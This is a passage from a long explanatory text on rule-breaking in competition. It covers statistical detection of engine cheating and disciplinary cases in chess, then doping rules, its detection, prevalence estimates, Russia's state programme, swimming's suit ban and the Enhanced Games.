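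First, an engine evaluates the possible moves in each position, measuring them in pawns. An evaluation of +1.5 means that a player's advantage is equivalent to a pawn and a half. The model then gives each move a probability based on how much worse it is than the best one. In the simpler of two versions that Regan describes, the probability of move *i* is

pᵢ = p₁ × exp(−(δᵢ/s)^c).

Here p₁ is the probability that the player chooses the best move, and δᵢ is how much worse move *i* is, in pawns. The numbers s and c describe the player's skill. A low s means the player notices small differences between moves, and a high c means the player avoids large mistakes. Regan estimates how s and c vary with Elo rating, which lets him predict the moves of a typical player at any level.

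Suppose c is 0.5 and a position has only two sensible moves, one 0.4 pawns worse than the other. A player with an s of 0.1 chooses the better move 88 percent of the time, and one with an s of 0.4 chooses it 73 percent of the time. Adding these probabilities over a tournament gives the expected number of agreements with the engine. If an honest player averages a 0.55 chance of matching the engine over 250 moves, the expected number is 137.5. Assuming for simplicity that the moves are independent and equally predictable, the standard deviation, which measures how much the total varies by luck, is about 7.9. The *z-score* is the difference between the actual and expected totals, divided by the standard deviation. A player who matches the engine 158 times has a z-score of 2.6.

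About one honest player in 160 will have a z-score of 2.5 or more by luck alone. Such a score seems to be strong evidence against a player whom an arbiter already suspects, but testing many players will produce many such scores from honest play. An organiser who tests 400 players every week will run more than 20,000 tests a year, and about 130 honest performances will pass 2.5. Luck alone produces a z-score of 5 about once in 3.5 million tests, so with that threshold the organiser would expect less than one false alarm in a century. FIDE's *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship*, a disciplinary decision from August 2025, explains that a z-score of 2.5 can count against a player if there is further evidence, such as a phone.

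A high threshold protects honest players but also careful cheats. Suppose the player in the example takes three engine moves in each of nine games, which was enough to score 0.85 in Keren's simulation. If the moves are of ordinary difficulty, the 27 assisted moves add about 12 agreements and raise the expected z-score to only 1.5. If they are hard moves that an honest player would find one time in five, they raise it to about 2.7. Either result could easily be luck. Regan's tests also measure things other than agreement with the engine's first choice, such as the size of a player's errors, so they might reveal somewhat more. But even with several tests, a single tournament gives limited evidence about someone who cheats rarely.

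### The Shevchenko case

Kirill Shevchenko was a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, and one of the world's top 100 players when he entered the Spanish Team Championship in October 2024. His opponents reported suspicious behaviour from the start, and arbiters noticed that he kept returning to the same toilet cubicle. On 13 October, the second day of the event, a search of the cubicle found a phone with a handwritten note asking people not to touch it because a guest would need it at night. The organisers expelled him, and FIDE suspended him on 18 October. The same day, he admitted by email that he had used a phone during his game against Francisco Vallejo Pons. He later said he had gone to the toilet several times to open the app of Lichess, a free chess website, and had stopped leaving the board around move 29 or 30.

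Regan's analysis was not enough to convict him. In the Vallejo game alone, three of eight tests reached a z-score of 2.5, but FIDE's Fair Play Commission, which investigates cheating, accepted that it could not single out one game and ignore the other tests. It argued that the statistics did not show he was innocent either. The appeal panel relied on his confession, supported by the phone and what people had seen him do. It gave no weight to another phone, which cleaning staff had found the day before, because nobody had produced evidence that it existed. The panel noted that the standard of proof in such cases is "comfortable satisfaction", which is lower than certainty.

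Shevchenko's first hearing, in March 2025, ended in a three-year ban with one year suspended. The panel treated his conduct as attempted cheating and let him keep his title. Both sides appealed. His lawyer called the attempt clumsy and asked for a ban of no more than 12 months, while the Fair Play Commission wanted his title revoked as a deterrent. In August 2025, the appeal panel rejected the distinction between cheating and attempting to cheat because he had confessed to cheating. It did not accept clumsiness as an excuse, and it revoked his title. According to FIDE's summary, the active part of the ban ended on 18 October 2026, but he will remain on probation for another year.

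Penalties in earlier cases varied. Gaioz Nigalidze lost his grandmaster title and received a three-year ban for using an engine on an iPod. Igors Rausis also lost his title and received a six-year ban after confessing to repeated violations, whereas a player named Vermeulen received only a one-year ban for running an engine on his phone. For a professional, losing the title may matter more than a year without tournaments, because it affects invitations and fees for as long as the player stays in chess. In all these cases the federation had an admission or knew about a device, so they don't show how many players cheat without confessing or having a device discovered.

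### Policing games on the internet

Online players can run an engine on the same computer as the game, with no arbiter in the room. Websites therefore rely on software that compares moves with an engine's choices and looks for odd behaviour, such as spending the same time on easy and difficult moves. TarjeiJS reports in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures* that Chess.com, the largest chess website, handled 85 percent of accounts automatically in 2025 and checked more than 100 features of play. Nearly 40 percent of the accounts it closed were at most two weeks old, and half had played no more than 52 games.

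Chess.com closed 152,000 accounts for cheating in January 2026, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2026). That was 0.52 percent of its active users, up from 0.48 percent in December and about 0.3 percent at the time of the 2025 report. The company closed 163,856 accounts in May, according to *Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com* (2026), and 148,623 in June, according to *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). The rising share could mean more cheating, better detection or both. The figures also count accounts, not people. Someone who loses an account can easily open another, so the penalty for cheating anonymously is small however good detection becomes.

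Titled players have more to lose, and Chess.com treats them more cautiously. Korley writes in *Titled Review Process Explained* that the company closes a titled player's account only if every reviewer finds the evidence conclusive. It closed 20 titled players' accounts in May 2026 and 18 in June.

Many of these players compete in Titled Tuesday, a weekly online event with prize money. To estimate the cheating rate, Chess.com's staff counted players whose results were better than expected and compared the total with the number that luck would produce. For example, if luck would produce eight such results among 400 players and the event has 12, the surplus of four suggests a cheating rate of about 1 percent. TarjeiJS reports in *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* that the estimate was below 2 percent for most events. Between March 2023 and March 2024, the company closed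 the accounts of 1.1 percent of participants for cheating.

The same figures show that results alone miss many cheats. Chess.com eventually closed the accounts of 3.6 percent of the 674 players who did better than expected at least once (about 24 people) and 0.7 percent of the 3,666 who never did (about 26 people). About half of the cheats it caught had therefore never produced an unusually good result. Looking for a surplus of good results is likely to miss people who cheat in moderation, or who have cheated for so long that their ratings already reflect it. The estimate of 2 percent could therefore be too low, and Chess.com also has a commercial interest in a low figure.

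In September 2025, Chess.com made Proctor, a monitoring program that gives the company video of players, compulsory for everyone in Titled Tuesday and a smaller weekly event. Rozovsky (2025) reports in *Fair Play Update* that each Titled Tuesday had more than 400 players. According to *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events*, account closures for cheating in prize events then fell by 50 percent, and the cases that used to need long statistical investigations almost disappeared. Six cases remained in which the video clearly showed a violation, including one where someone nearby commented on the position.

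Closures fell by only half, which is less than the title suggests, and the count misses anyone who fooled the cameras. The change in the kind of case is more convincing, because suspiciously good results should have continued if players had just learned to cheat off camera. Titled players still cheat in ordinary online games, where Proctor is not compulsory. In November 2025, Rozovsky reported 16 closures of titled players' accounts, all but a couple of them for games outside prize events, so some people evidently cheat even when there is no money to win.

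### The Kramnik ruling

When cheating is hard to prove, honest players find it hard to clear themselves. Vladimir Kramnik, the world champion from 2000 to 2007, began writing on social media in 2023 about what he considered widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday. He named players, published their winning streaks and other statistics, and called the event "Cheating Tuesdays". In May 2024 he used that phrase as the heading for a list of 12 top players. He also repeatedly questioned the online play of Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster.

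The Czech grandmaster David Navara told FIDE that the accusations had disturbed his sleep and concentration, caused panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and led to a 68-point fall in his rating. Friends of Naroditsky, who died in October 2025 at 29, described him as obsessed with proving his innocence. FIDE's Fair Play Commission mentioned his death only as context and did not attribute it to the accusations. Kramnik denied bullying anyone. He argued he had published accurate statistics and asked for investigations, and was not responsible for what others concluded.

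The Fair Play Commission asked several experts, including Regan, to examine Kramnik's claims. They agreed that the winning streaks of the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura were consistent with honest play. David Smerdon, an economist and grandmaster, applied Kramnik's criteria to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found only normal variation. Blitz games give each player a few minutes, so people can play thousands of them against weaker opponents. Somebody who wins 90 percent of these games has a 1.5 percent chance of winning the next 40 in a row, but anyone searching a record of 10,000 such games should expect to find about 15 streaks of at least that length.

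In July 2026, a panel of FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission found Kramnik guilty on most of the charges. FIDE's *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik* records that all three members agreed he had bullied players and failed to act as a role model, but they divided on whether he had made reckless accusations. The majority held that naming players alongside suspicious statistics could amount to an accusation, even without an explicit claim that they had cheated. The chairman, Khaled Arfa, disagreed, arguing that publishing statistics is not an accusation and that other leading players had also voiced suspicions. The panel objected to how Kramnik had used his method in public. According to FIDE's summary, it did not decide whether the method, which he had not fully disclosed, was valid.

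The panel banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. Kramnik appealed, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). He is also suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000.

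FIDE wants players to report suspicions confidentially, so that investigators can test them before anyone's reputation suffers. This rule is sensible because cheating is hard to prove, but players have to trust that somebody is investigating. Kramnik said that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored his requests. Chess.com usually closed titled players' accounts privately in the past, but since 2024 it has publicly marked those it closes for cheating in prize events, unless the player is under 18. Publishing proven cases lets players see that the rules are enforced without exposing everyone who comes under suspicion.

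### Preparation, where nobody abstains

Before a game, professionals use engines to study openings and look for weaknesses in an opponent's play, then memorise what they find, sometimes for 20 moves or more. Recalling an engine's move during the game breaks no rule, but a player who reads the same move from a phone could lose a title. Engine preparation is allowed partly because memory has always been part of what chess tests. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because arbiters can search a toilet for a hidden phone but cannot tell whether a player found an idea alone or copied it from an engine last week.

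Access to chess computers makes people better at chess. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studied the spread of home chess computers from the late 1970s, when players in Western Europe could buy them and players in the Soviet Union mostly could not. It found that the computers helped people improve by standing in for human training partners, who were scarce in many places. They were an imperfect substitute because they did not blunder the way people do, so players who trained with them got less practice at exploiting human mistakes. Newer engines from the Maia project, which Keren describes, may help with this because they are trained to predict the moves of people at different levels instead of finding the best move.

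Professional players of the board game Go went through the same change faster. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, four games to one. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. After programs became stronger than people, the professionals chose better moves and departed from known play more often. But the study used an AI program to judge the moves, and players now learn from similar programs, so some of the improvement may be memorised answers, which don't help once an opponent plays something unexpected.

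Lee's own account is gloomier. He said he retired in 2019 because even the best human player could no longer be the best at Go. In 2024, he told *The New York Times* that since AI arrived, people had lost much of the awe they once felt for originality in the game. His account is compatible with the study, since players can make better moves while depending more on a program to tell them which moves are good. An individual professional cannot easily stop studying with AI, because opponents will continue to use it.

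Opening preparation is mostly a contest in the sense used earlier. If every player spends another hour a day memorising engine moves, the order of finish should change little. Chess960, which the former world champion Bobby Fischer introduced in 1996, makes engines less useful for preparation instead of banning them. A random draw arranges the pieces behind the pawns, with the bishops on opposite colours and the king between the rooks, which allows 960 starting positions.

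Nobody can memorise deep preparation for all 960 starting positions in Chess960, and players learn which one they will get only shortly before the game. The Amish black-box phone worked in a similar way, by changing the equipment so that members had less opportunity to break the rule. FIDE will hold a Chess960 world championship, under the name Freestyle, in 2027. Players can still use engines for general training, and an engine plays the 960 positions as easily as the usual one, so the game needs the same ban on assistance during play.

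### Chess with an engine as partner

Some chess events lift the ban. In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer. People later called a human and computer playing together a *centaur*. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recalled that the match ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month before. Because both players could check their calculations by computer, he had lost his advantage in calculating.

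A 2005 tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won. Kasparov thought their skill at directing the engines had mattered more than chess knowledge or computing power.

*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compares results from ordinary, centaur (human plus engine) and engine tournaments. It found that ability at ordinary chess no longer explained who did well once people could use engines. Players still differed in how well they worked with engines, but this skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their strength without them. An engine replaces a person's calculation, but the person still makes decisions such as which engine to trust when two disagree. These tournaments attracted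 people who liked experimenting with computers, so the negative relationship might not hold among professionals. Even so, the findings are evidence against assuming that the best person at a task will also be the best at supervising a machine that does it.

Skill at directing an engine may also be useful only for a limited time. Modern engines rarely make mistakes that a person can correct. The main federation for correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, permits engines, and the great majority of top-level games now end in draws. This may be partly because chess is naturally a draw when both sides play well. Even so, the most careful player can seldom add enough to an engine's play to beat another person with an engine.

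### Why people still pay to watch humans

Engines play better chess than humans, but their tournaments, which stream free online, attract far smaller audiences than the leading human players. In 2025 the Esports World Cup, a festival of competitive gaming, offered $1.5 million in prizes for human chess. Engines have made these events easier to follow, because broadcasts display an engine's evaluation after each move. A viewer who barely knows the rules can see that a grandmaster has made a mistake, perhaps before the grandmaster notices.

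Chess.com's roughly 200 million members are weaker evidence of this demand, since many of them join to play. But playing depends on the same preference for human competition. People who enjoy trying to beat another person get little from watching two machines play, and they usually feel cheated if they discover that an opponent used an engine, however good the moves were.

This demand protects players from competition by engines. In the two-producer example, an outsider with the tool could undo the agreement by taking the members' customers. Stockfish is far stronger than any grandmaster, but it cannot take a grandmaster's place in a tournament because the organisers will not admit it and the audience did not come to see it. A player's only relevant rivals are other people, who must all accept the rules to compete. The ban therefore covers nearly all of them, and organisers only have to catch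 entrants who secretly use engines.

Few ordinary goods have this protection. People who buy flour or insurance mostly care about quality and price. Some customers will pay for how something was made, as with Amish furniture and quilts, but this preference seems to depend on what the purchase is for. Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer found in *The Handmade Effect* (2015) that people were more inclined to buy handmade products as gifts for loved ones, but not for more distant recipients. They also paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted it to express love than when they wanted the best performance for their money.

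Customers who want human work still need a way to recognise it. A chess audience can watch the players at the board, with arbiters nearby and a federation that can ban cheats. Someone who buys a handmade chair usually sees only the finished chair and has to trust the seller. If machine-made copies look the same and cost less, dishonest sellers can pass them off as handmade and charge the higher price. Honest makers then need checks like the arbiters and scans used in chess to keep their premium.

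## Drug bans in sport: a restriction that many competitors break

Spectators cannot tell from a race whether drugs helped the runners, much as buyers cannot tell from a chair whether it was made by hand. Sports organisations try to give some assurance through the World Anti-Doping Code, a common set of rules that the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) first adopted in 2003. Nobody can enter the Olympics without accepting the Code, so it covers almost all the rivals who matter to an elite athlete, as the rules in chess do, but detection is much harder.

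### What the Code forbids

WADA updates its list of prohibited substances and methods every year. It can list anything that meets two of three criteria: it may improve performance, it may harm the athlete's health, or it violates the "spirit of sport". The last criterion leaves a lot to WADA's judgement. The list includes erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells and so carry more oxygen. Sleeping in a tent that imitates the thin air of high altitude can have a similar but weaker effect, but WADA decided in 2006 not to ban the tents. EPO and muscle-building anabolic steroids are banned all year, while many stimulants are banned only during competitions.

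Athletes who need a listed drug for medical reasons can apply for an exemption. The French anti-doping agency (AFLD) counts 283 requests in its *Activity Report 2025* (2026). It considered 21 percent of them admissible and granted 83 percent of those, or about 49 exemptions.

The Code imposes strict liability. If a laboratory finds a prohibited substance in an athlete's sample, the athlete has broken the rules, whether or not anyone can show intent. The standard ban for steroids or EPO is four years, but an athlete who proves that the use was unintentional usually gets two years or less. Without strict liability, anti-doping agencies would have to prove what an athlete knew, and many cheats could blame a contaminated food supplement. The drawback is that athletes who really did take a contaminated supplement have to prove it.

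### Testing all year round

A steroid can leave the body before a competition while the muscle it helped build remains, so tests on race day mainly catch careless users. World Aquatics, the international swimming federation, reports that 4,073 of the 5,345 samples in its 2025 programme were taken outside competitions.

Leading athletes must tell the authorities where they are so that testers can make surprise visits. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* explains that those in the highest risk group must name one hour of every day when a tester can find them. Three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months count as a violation, even if the athlete has never tested positive. The sprinter Christian Coleman, the 2019 world champion over 100 metres, missed the Tokyo Olympics because he was banned for such a violation. In the last three months of 2025, UK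 Anti-Doping carried out 2,151 tests, of which five were positive, and confirmed ten failures to comply with the reporting rules. These rules are far more intrusive than the cameras that Chess.com uses during prize events, and honest athletes bear most of the burden.

Some drugs leave the body so quickly that even surprise tests often miss them. EPO may be undetectable within days, and small doses sooner, but its effects on the blood last for weeks. The Athlete Biological Passport uses these effects as evidence of doping. Cycling introduced it in 2009 and athletics in 2011 (Faiss, Saugy and colleagues, 2020, *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*).

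The passport is a record of an athlete's blood values over many tests. Two of the most useful are haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and the percentage of red cells that are newly made. Both rise while an athlete takes EPO. After the athlete stops, haemoglobin stays high for a while, but the body makes fewer red cells, so the percentage of new ones drops. An infusion of the athlete's own stored blood has a similar effect. One common index, the OFF-score, is the haemoglobin level in grams per litre minus 60 times the square root of the percentage of new cells. An athlete with a haemoglobin of 150 and 1 percent new cells scores 90. If the values change to 165 and 0.4 percent, the score rises to 127.

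A computer model compares each reading with the athlete's own history. Suppose that men's haemoglobin averages 150, with a standard deviation of 10 between men and 5 between tests of the same man. Then 99 percent of first readings from men who aren't doping should lie between about 121 and 179. If one man's first five readings average 145, his expected range narrows to between 131 and 159. A reading of 165 would have been normal before those tests but is now suspicious. Illness or altitude could also explain it, so a case goes ahead only if three experts agree that doping is the likely cause. Athletes who know how the passport works can take small, frequent doses that keep their values inside the range.

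### The doping game

Kjetil Haugen's *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (2004) uses game theory to model an athlete's choice of whether to dope. Two equally good athletes compete for a prize, and the loser gets nothing. If both dope or neither does, each wins half the time. If only one dopes, that athlete always wins. The table shows the average payoffs when the prize is 100, a doper has a 10 percent chance of being caught, and the penalty for being caught is 200, so the expected penalty for doping is 20.

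| | B stays clean | B dopes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays clean** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 80 |
| **A dopes** | A gets 80, B gets 0 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

A gains 30 by doping, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore dope and end up with 30 each, instead of the 50 each would get if neither doped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one with two producers and one tool.

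Doping raises an athlete's chance of winning by 50 percentage points in either case, so it stops being worthwhile only when the expected penalty exceeds half the prize. The penalty must therefore exceed 500, or five times the prize, if the chance of detection is 10 percent, and 5,000 if it is 1 percent. Organisers can also reduce the temptation by narrowing the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes. If the loser in this example received 60, doping would increase an athlete's average prize by only 20, which equals the expected penalty. Aleksander Berentsen, in *The Economics of Doping* (2002), instead proposed making punishments depend on where the athlete finished.

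Beliefs about the rival make no difference in Haugen's game, but they can matter a great deal when several athletes compete for a limited number of places. Suppose eight equal athletes compete for four places in a national squad, each worth 100, and the expected penalty for doping is 60. If the other seven are clean, doping raises an athlete's chance of a place from 50 to 100 percent. That gain is worth 50, less than the expected penalty, so the athlete stays clean. If three of the others dope, a clean athlete competes with four people for the one remaining place and has a 20 percent chance. Doping is then worth 80, so the athlete dopes. With the same tests and penalties, two outcomes are stable, one in which nobody dopes and one in which six of the eight do. With a single prize, each additional doper would instead make doping less worthwhile for the next one by reducing what they can expect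 to win.

*Racing Clean in a Tainted World*, a study of clean British distance runners' views, describes a "vicious circle" in which both real and suspected doping make athletes more likely to dope. The runners' suspicions had some basis, since 15 of the 108 medals in Olympic endurance running events in 2008, 2012 and 2016 went to athletes who had served a doping ban at some point. Testing may therefore do more than catch cheats, if it persuades honest athletes that their rivals are honest.

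### How many athletes dope

Worldwide, 0.78 percent of samples tested positive in 2024, according to a WADA figure that AFLD cites. In 2023 the share was 0.80 percent of 288,865 samples, up from 0.77 percent the year before, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. The share of athletes who test positive could be higher. Swimming's 2025 programme took about three samples from each athlete, and at that rate 0.78 percent of samples could mean 2.3 percent of athletes. The figure also depends on whom the authorities test. In India, 3.7 percent of samples (260 of 7,113) were positive in 2024, according to Dawn's *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year* (2025).

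Anonymous surveys suggest that doping is much more common. In 2011, WADA invited researchers to develop such a survey, and they tried it at the world athletics championships in Daegu, South Korea, and at the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reported the main results. About 93 percent of the athletes they approached took part, for a total of 2,167 respondents, including 1,203 in Daegu.

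Their method lets people admit to doping without exposing themselves. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If it fell on one of the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. The tablet recorded only "yes" or "no", so no one could tell which question an athlete had answered.

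The researchers could still estimate the total. On average, a proportion *p* = 0.671 of people have a birthday that leads to the doping question, and about half of the others should answer "yes" to the harmless one. If λ is the overall share of "yes" answers, the estimated share of dopers is

(λ − 0.5 × (1 − p)) / p.

An estimated 43.6 percent of athletes in Daegu admitted to doping when asked about it, as did 57.1 percent at the Pan-Arab Games. In a group of 1,000 athletes giving 457 "yes" answers, about 329 would have answered the harmless question, and roughly 165 of them would have said yes. The other 292 "yes" answers would have come from the 671 athletes who answered about doping, or about 44 percent of them. In Daegu, only two of the 440 athletes who gave samples for drug tests had tested positive.

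Some athletes answered so fast that they may have tapped "yes" without reading. When Ulrich and colleagues left out the fastest 30 percent or more, the estimates fell to 30 or 31 percent for Daegu and between 45 and 49 percent for the Pan-Arab Games. Careless answers push an estimate towards 50 percent, so they distort lower figures more. If a fifth of the remaining Daegu athletes had answered at random, the true share would be about 25 percent. Dopers who lied would have lowered the estimate.

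Andrea Petróczi, one of the researchers on the 2018 paper, later challenged its estimates using a second survey from the same two events. In that survey, athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) estimated from these answers that 21.2 percent of athletes in Daegu and 10.6 percent at the Pan-Arab Games had doped. It also reported signs that many athletes had not followed the instructions. In Daegu, about one in eight chose the answer "0 or 5", when only one in 16 should have. The researchers estimated that 32 percent of athletes there had ignored the instructions.

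Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that this was a different survey, not a reanalysis of the original answers. They also pointed out that the second survey, analysed in the same way, implied that only 8.6 percent of athletes at the Pan-Arab Games took vitamins or other supplements. Other research suggests about 70 percent, and the yes-or-no method found the same there. Athletes had to count the true statements in their heads, so some may have lost track and reported too few. A model that allows for this gives doping rates of at least 36.7 percent in Daegu and 39.9 percent at the Pan-Arab Games.

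The supplement figure casts serious doubt on the lower estimates, but it does not establish the higher ones. The new model fits the Pan-Arab answers better than the old model does but fits the Daegu answers worse, so the survey answers are not enough to show which model is right.

Blood tests provide a separate check, because the authorities took blood from every athlete in Daegu. Faiss and colleagues compared endurance athletes' blood values with two sets of expected values, one assuming that nobody had doped and the other that everybody had taken small doses of EPO. The actual values lay 18 percent of the way from the first set to the second. This method does not depend on athletes' honesty, but it misses steroids and most other drugs. It also relies on a simulated population of clean athletes and on guesses about how many competitors had trained at altitude.

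| Evidence from Daegu, 2011 | Estimated share doping | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Positive drug tests | 0.5% of those tested | – |
| Blood values, endurance athletes only (Faiss and colleagues) | 18% | 14–22% |
| Count of true statements (Petróczi and colleagues) | 21.2% | 9.7–32.7% |
| Yes-or-no survey (Ulrich and colleagues) | 43.6% | 39.4–47.9% |

Estimates for sport more widely are lower. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies that used surveys of this kind and estimated that 13 to 14 percent of competitive athletes had doped in the past year. Many of the samples came from Germany and from athletes below international level. Fewer than half of the studies checked whether respondents followed the instructions, and in those that did, an average of 29 percent of respondents appeared not to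 have followed them.

The share of elite track and field athletes who doped in 2011 was therefore probably at least 15 percent and may have been over 40 percent. Both figures are far above the share who test positive. This comparison makes the tests look less effective than they are, because the surveys covered a whole year, while a urine sample may reveal doping only from the last few days or weeks. But if a fifth of the 440 athletes tested in Daegu had doped that year, 88 had broken the rule, and the tests at the championships caught two.

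None of these studies shows whether doping has become less common since then. Faiss and colleagues expected the new passport to reduce blood doping by the 2013 world championships in Moscow, but their estimate fell only from 18 to 15 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The Moscow anti-doping laboratory, which was then helping the Russian state hide doping, analysed the 2013 samples. The researchers had to correct for a systematic difference between its readings and those from Daegu.

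### Russia's state programme

In 2014 Vitaly Stepanov, a former employee of Russia's anti-doping agency, and his wife Yuliya, a runner who had doped, told the German broadcaster ARD about organised doping in Russian athletics. Grigory Rodchenkov, who had directed Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, fled to the United States and gave his own account in 2016. WADA appointed the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren to investigate, and he concluded that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had been involved in or benefited from the scheme between 2011 and 2015.

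For most of that period, when a Russian athlete's sample tested positive, the laboratory informed the sports ministry, where a deputy minister decided whether to protect the athlete. The laboratory then reported protected athletes' samples as negative. This would not work at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where foreign experts were present in the laboratory, so athletes stored clean urine months in advance. At night, staff passed the official bottles through a hole in the wall to the next room, security officers opened the supposedly tamper-proof caps, and the clean urine replaced the original samples.

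The laboratory had the equipment and skill to catch these athletes, but it answered to a government that wanted medals. In the doping game, protected athletes have almost no chance of being caught, so no penalty deters them. The cover-up also destroyed the evidence needed to punish individuals. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 Russian athletes of violations at Sochi because the evidence of a general scheme did not prove that each had taken part.

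A national agency can protect its athletes without falsifying results by testing too little, and a country that tests more will look worse in the international tables. The Athletics Integrity Unit, set up in 2017, tries to counter this by policing international athletes independently of their national federations. In 2026 the unit moved India's athletics federation into its highest risk category, which requires more testing of the national team. The unit's chair, David Howman, called India's domestic programme "simply not proportionate to the doping risk" (The Pioneer, *India remains on top in June list of global doping offenders*, 2026).

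### The swimsuit ban

Swimming has banned another performance aid with much less trouble. In 2008 and 2009, manufacturers sold suits made partly or wholly of polyurethane, which compressed the body, trapped air and helped swimmers float higher. Swimmers broke 43 world records at the 2009 world championships in Rome. Michael Phelps, wearing an older model, lost the 200 metres freestyle to Paul Biedermann, who acknowledged that his newer suit had helped. Phelps's coach threatened to keep him out of international events until the federation acted.

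From January 2010, the federation allowed only textile suits, and men's suits could extend no further than from the waist to the knee. This ban is simple to enforce because suits are visible and officials can check them before the race. Drug testing, by contrast, can require early-morning visits to athletes and arguments about probabilities. Most swimmers also lost little from the ban, because results depend on relative speed, and those with a contract for a slower brand had good reason to want the banned suits gone.

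The federation let the existing records stand. After the ban took effect, nobody broke a world record in a 50-metre pool until July 2011, when Ryan Lochte did so in the 200 metres individual medley. Biedermann's 2009 record for 400 metres freestyle lasted until 2025, and César Cielo's for 50 metres freestyle until 2026. The ban survived even though swimmers competed for up to 16 years against records set in equipment they were no longer allowed to use.

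### The Enhanced Games

On 24 May 2026, a private company called Enhanced Group held the Enhanced Games, a competition in Las Vegas that allowed performance-enhancing drugs. Michigan Public's *The Enhanced Games are Sunday* (2026) reported more than 40 entrants in swimming, sprinting and weightlifting, and $25 million in total prize money. Athletes could use substances approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, although some chose to compete without them, according to Outlook India's *Enhanced Games 2026* (2026). Dowling and Thurston (2026), in *We watched the first Enhanced Games live in Las Vegas*, describe Enhanced Group as a "sports media and wellness company", so it has a commercial interest in making enhancement look attractive.

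Only one of the 22 events produced a time or lift better than the official world record (GearJunkie, 2026). The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the record Cameron McEvoy had set earlier in the year. Outlook India's *Enhanced Games 2026 In Pics* (2026) notes that Gkolomeev was also wearing a banned suit, so nobody can tell how much the drugs contributed. Fred Kerley won the men's 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, which would have put him last in the Paris Olympic final. Mata (2026) judged that the women's winner, Tristan Evelyn, ran too slowly to get through several of the heats at the previous year's world championships.

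Three of the winners at the Enhanced Games said they had taken no drugs, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* (2026). This is poor evidence that drugs don't work. The field was small, few of the entrants were among the best in the world at the time, and the drug-free athletes may have been better to begin with. A fair test would compare the same athletes, or similar ones, with and without the drugs.

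The Enhanced Games paid better than most official competition. Frodyma (2026) reports in *Gkolomeev Wins $1.5 Million, Cody Miller Brings in $500,000* that Gkolomeev received $500,000 for winning two events and $1 million for beating the record. That was almost a quarter of the $6.6 million that the organisers paid out. A world title in athletics earned $70,000 in 2025. Folsom (2026) explains in *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format* that every entrant received something. Frodyma (2026) reports in *Ryan Lochte on Enhanced Games* that Lochte, who broke the first record after the suit ban, called the payments "life-changing" in an interview.

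WADA had called the idea dangerous and irresponsible long before the event. World Aquatics dismissed the result as a "circus, built on short-cuts" (Muller, 2026, *Enhanced Games*). In June 2025, World Aquatics had already adopted a rule that allows it to exclude from its own competitions anyone who takes part in or supports such an event. Enhanced sued World Aquatics, USA Swimming and WADA for $800 million, arguing that they were illegally suppressing a competitor. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in November 2025.

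A rival event can weaken a drug ban by giving suspended athletes somewhere else to compete. Kerley had signed up after the Athletics Integrity Unit suspended him in 2025 over missed tests. If an athlete used to lose 200 from a ban and a rival event now offers banned athletes 100, they lose half as much by being caught, and every test deters half as much. The event puts no new pressure to dope on athletes who want Olympic medals, because a doped swimmer in Las Vegas cannot take a clean swimmer's place in an Olympic final. In this respect it differs from a cheaper producer, which puts competitive pressure on producers who have agreed to avoid machinery.

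The event could also draw in athletes who have never failed a test. Hunter Armstrong, an American Olympic relay champion who competed in Las Vegas without taking drugs, said that eight members of the US national team had asked him how to enter the next Games. Stewart (2026), in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games, Getting Paid*, reports that they included world champions and Olympic gold medallists. They may be more interested in the pay than in the drugs, and asking commits them to nothing, whereas taking part could end their careers in official swimming. If some of the athletes most willing to dope leave, the sport they leave could become cleaner. One event is too little evidence to tell which effect will be larger, and much depends on whether Enhanced can keep paying prizes on this scale.

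### Whether to legalise drugs

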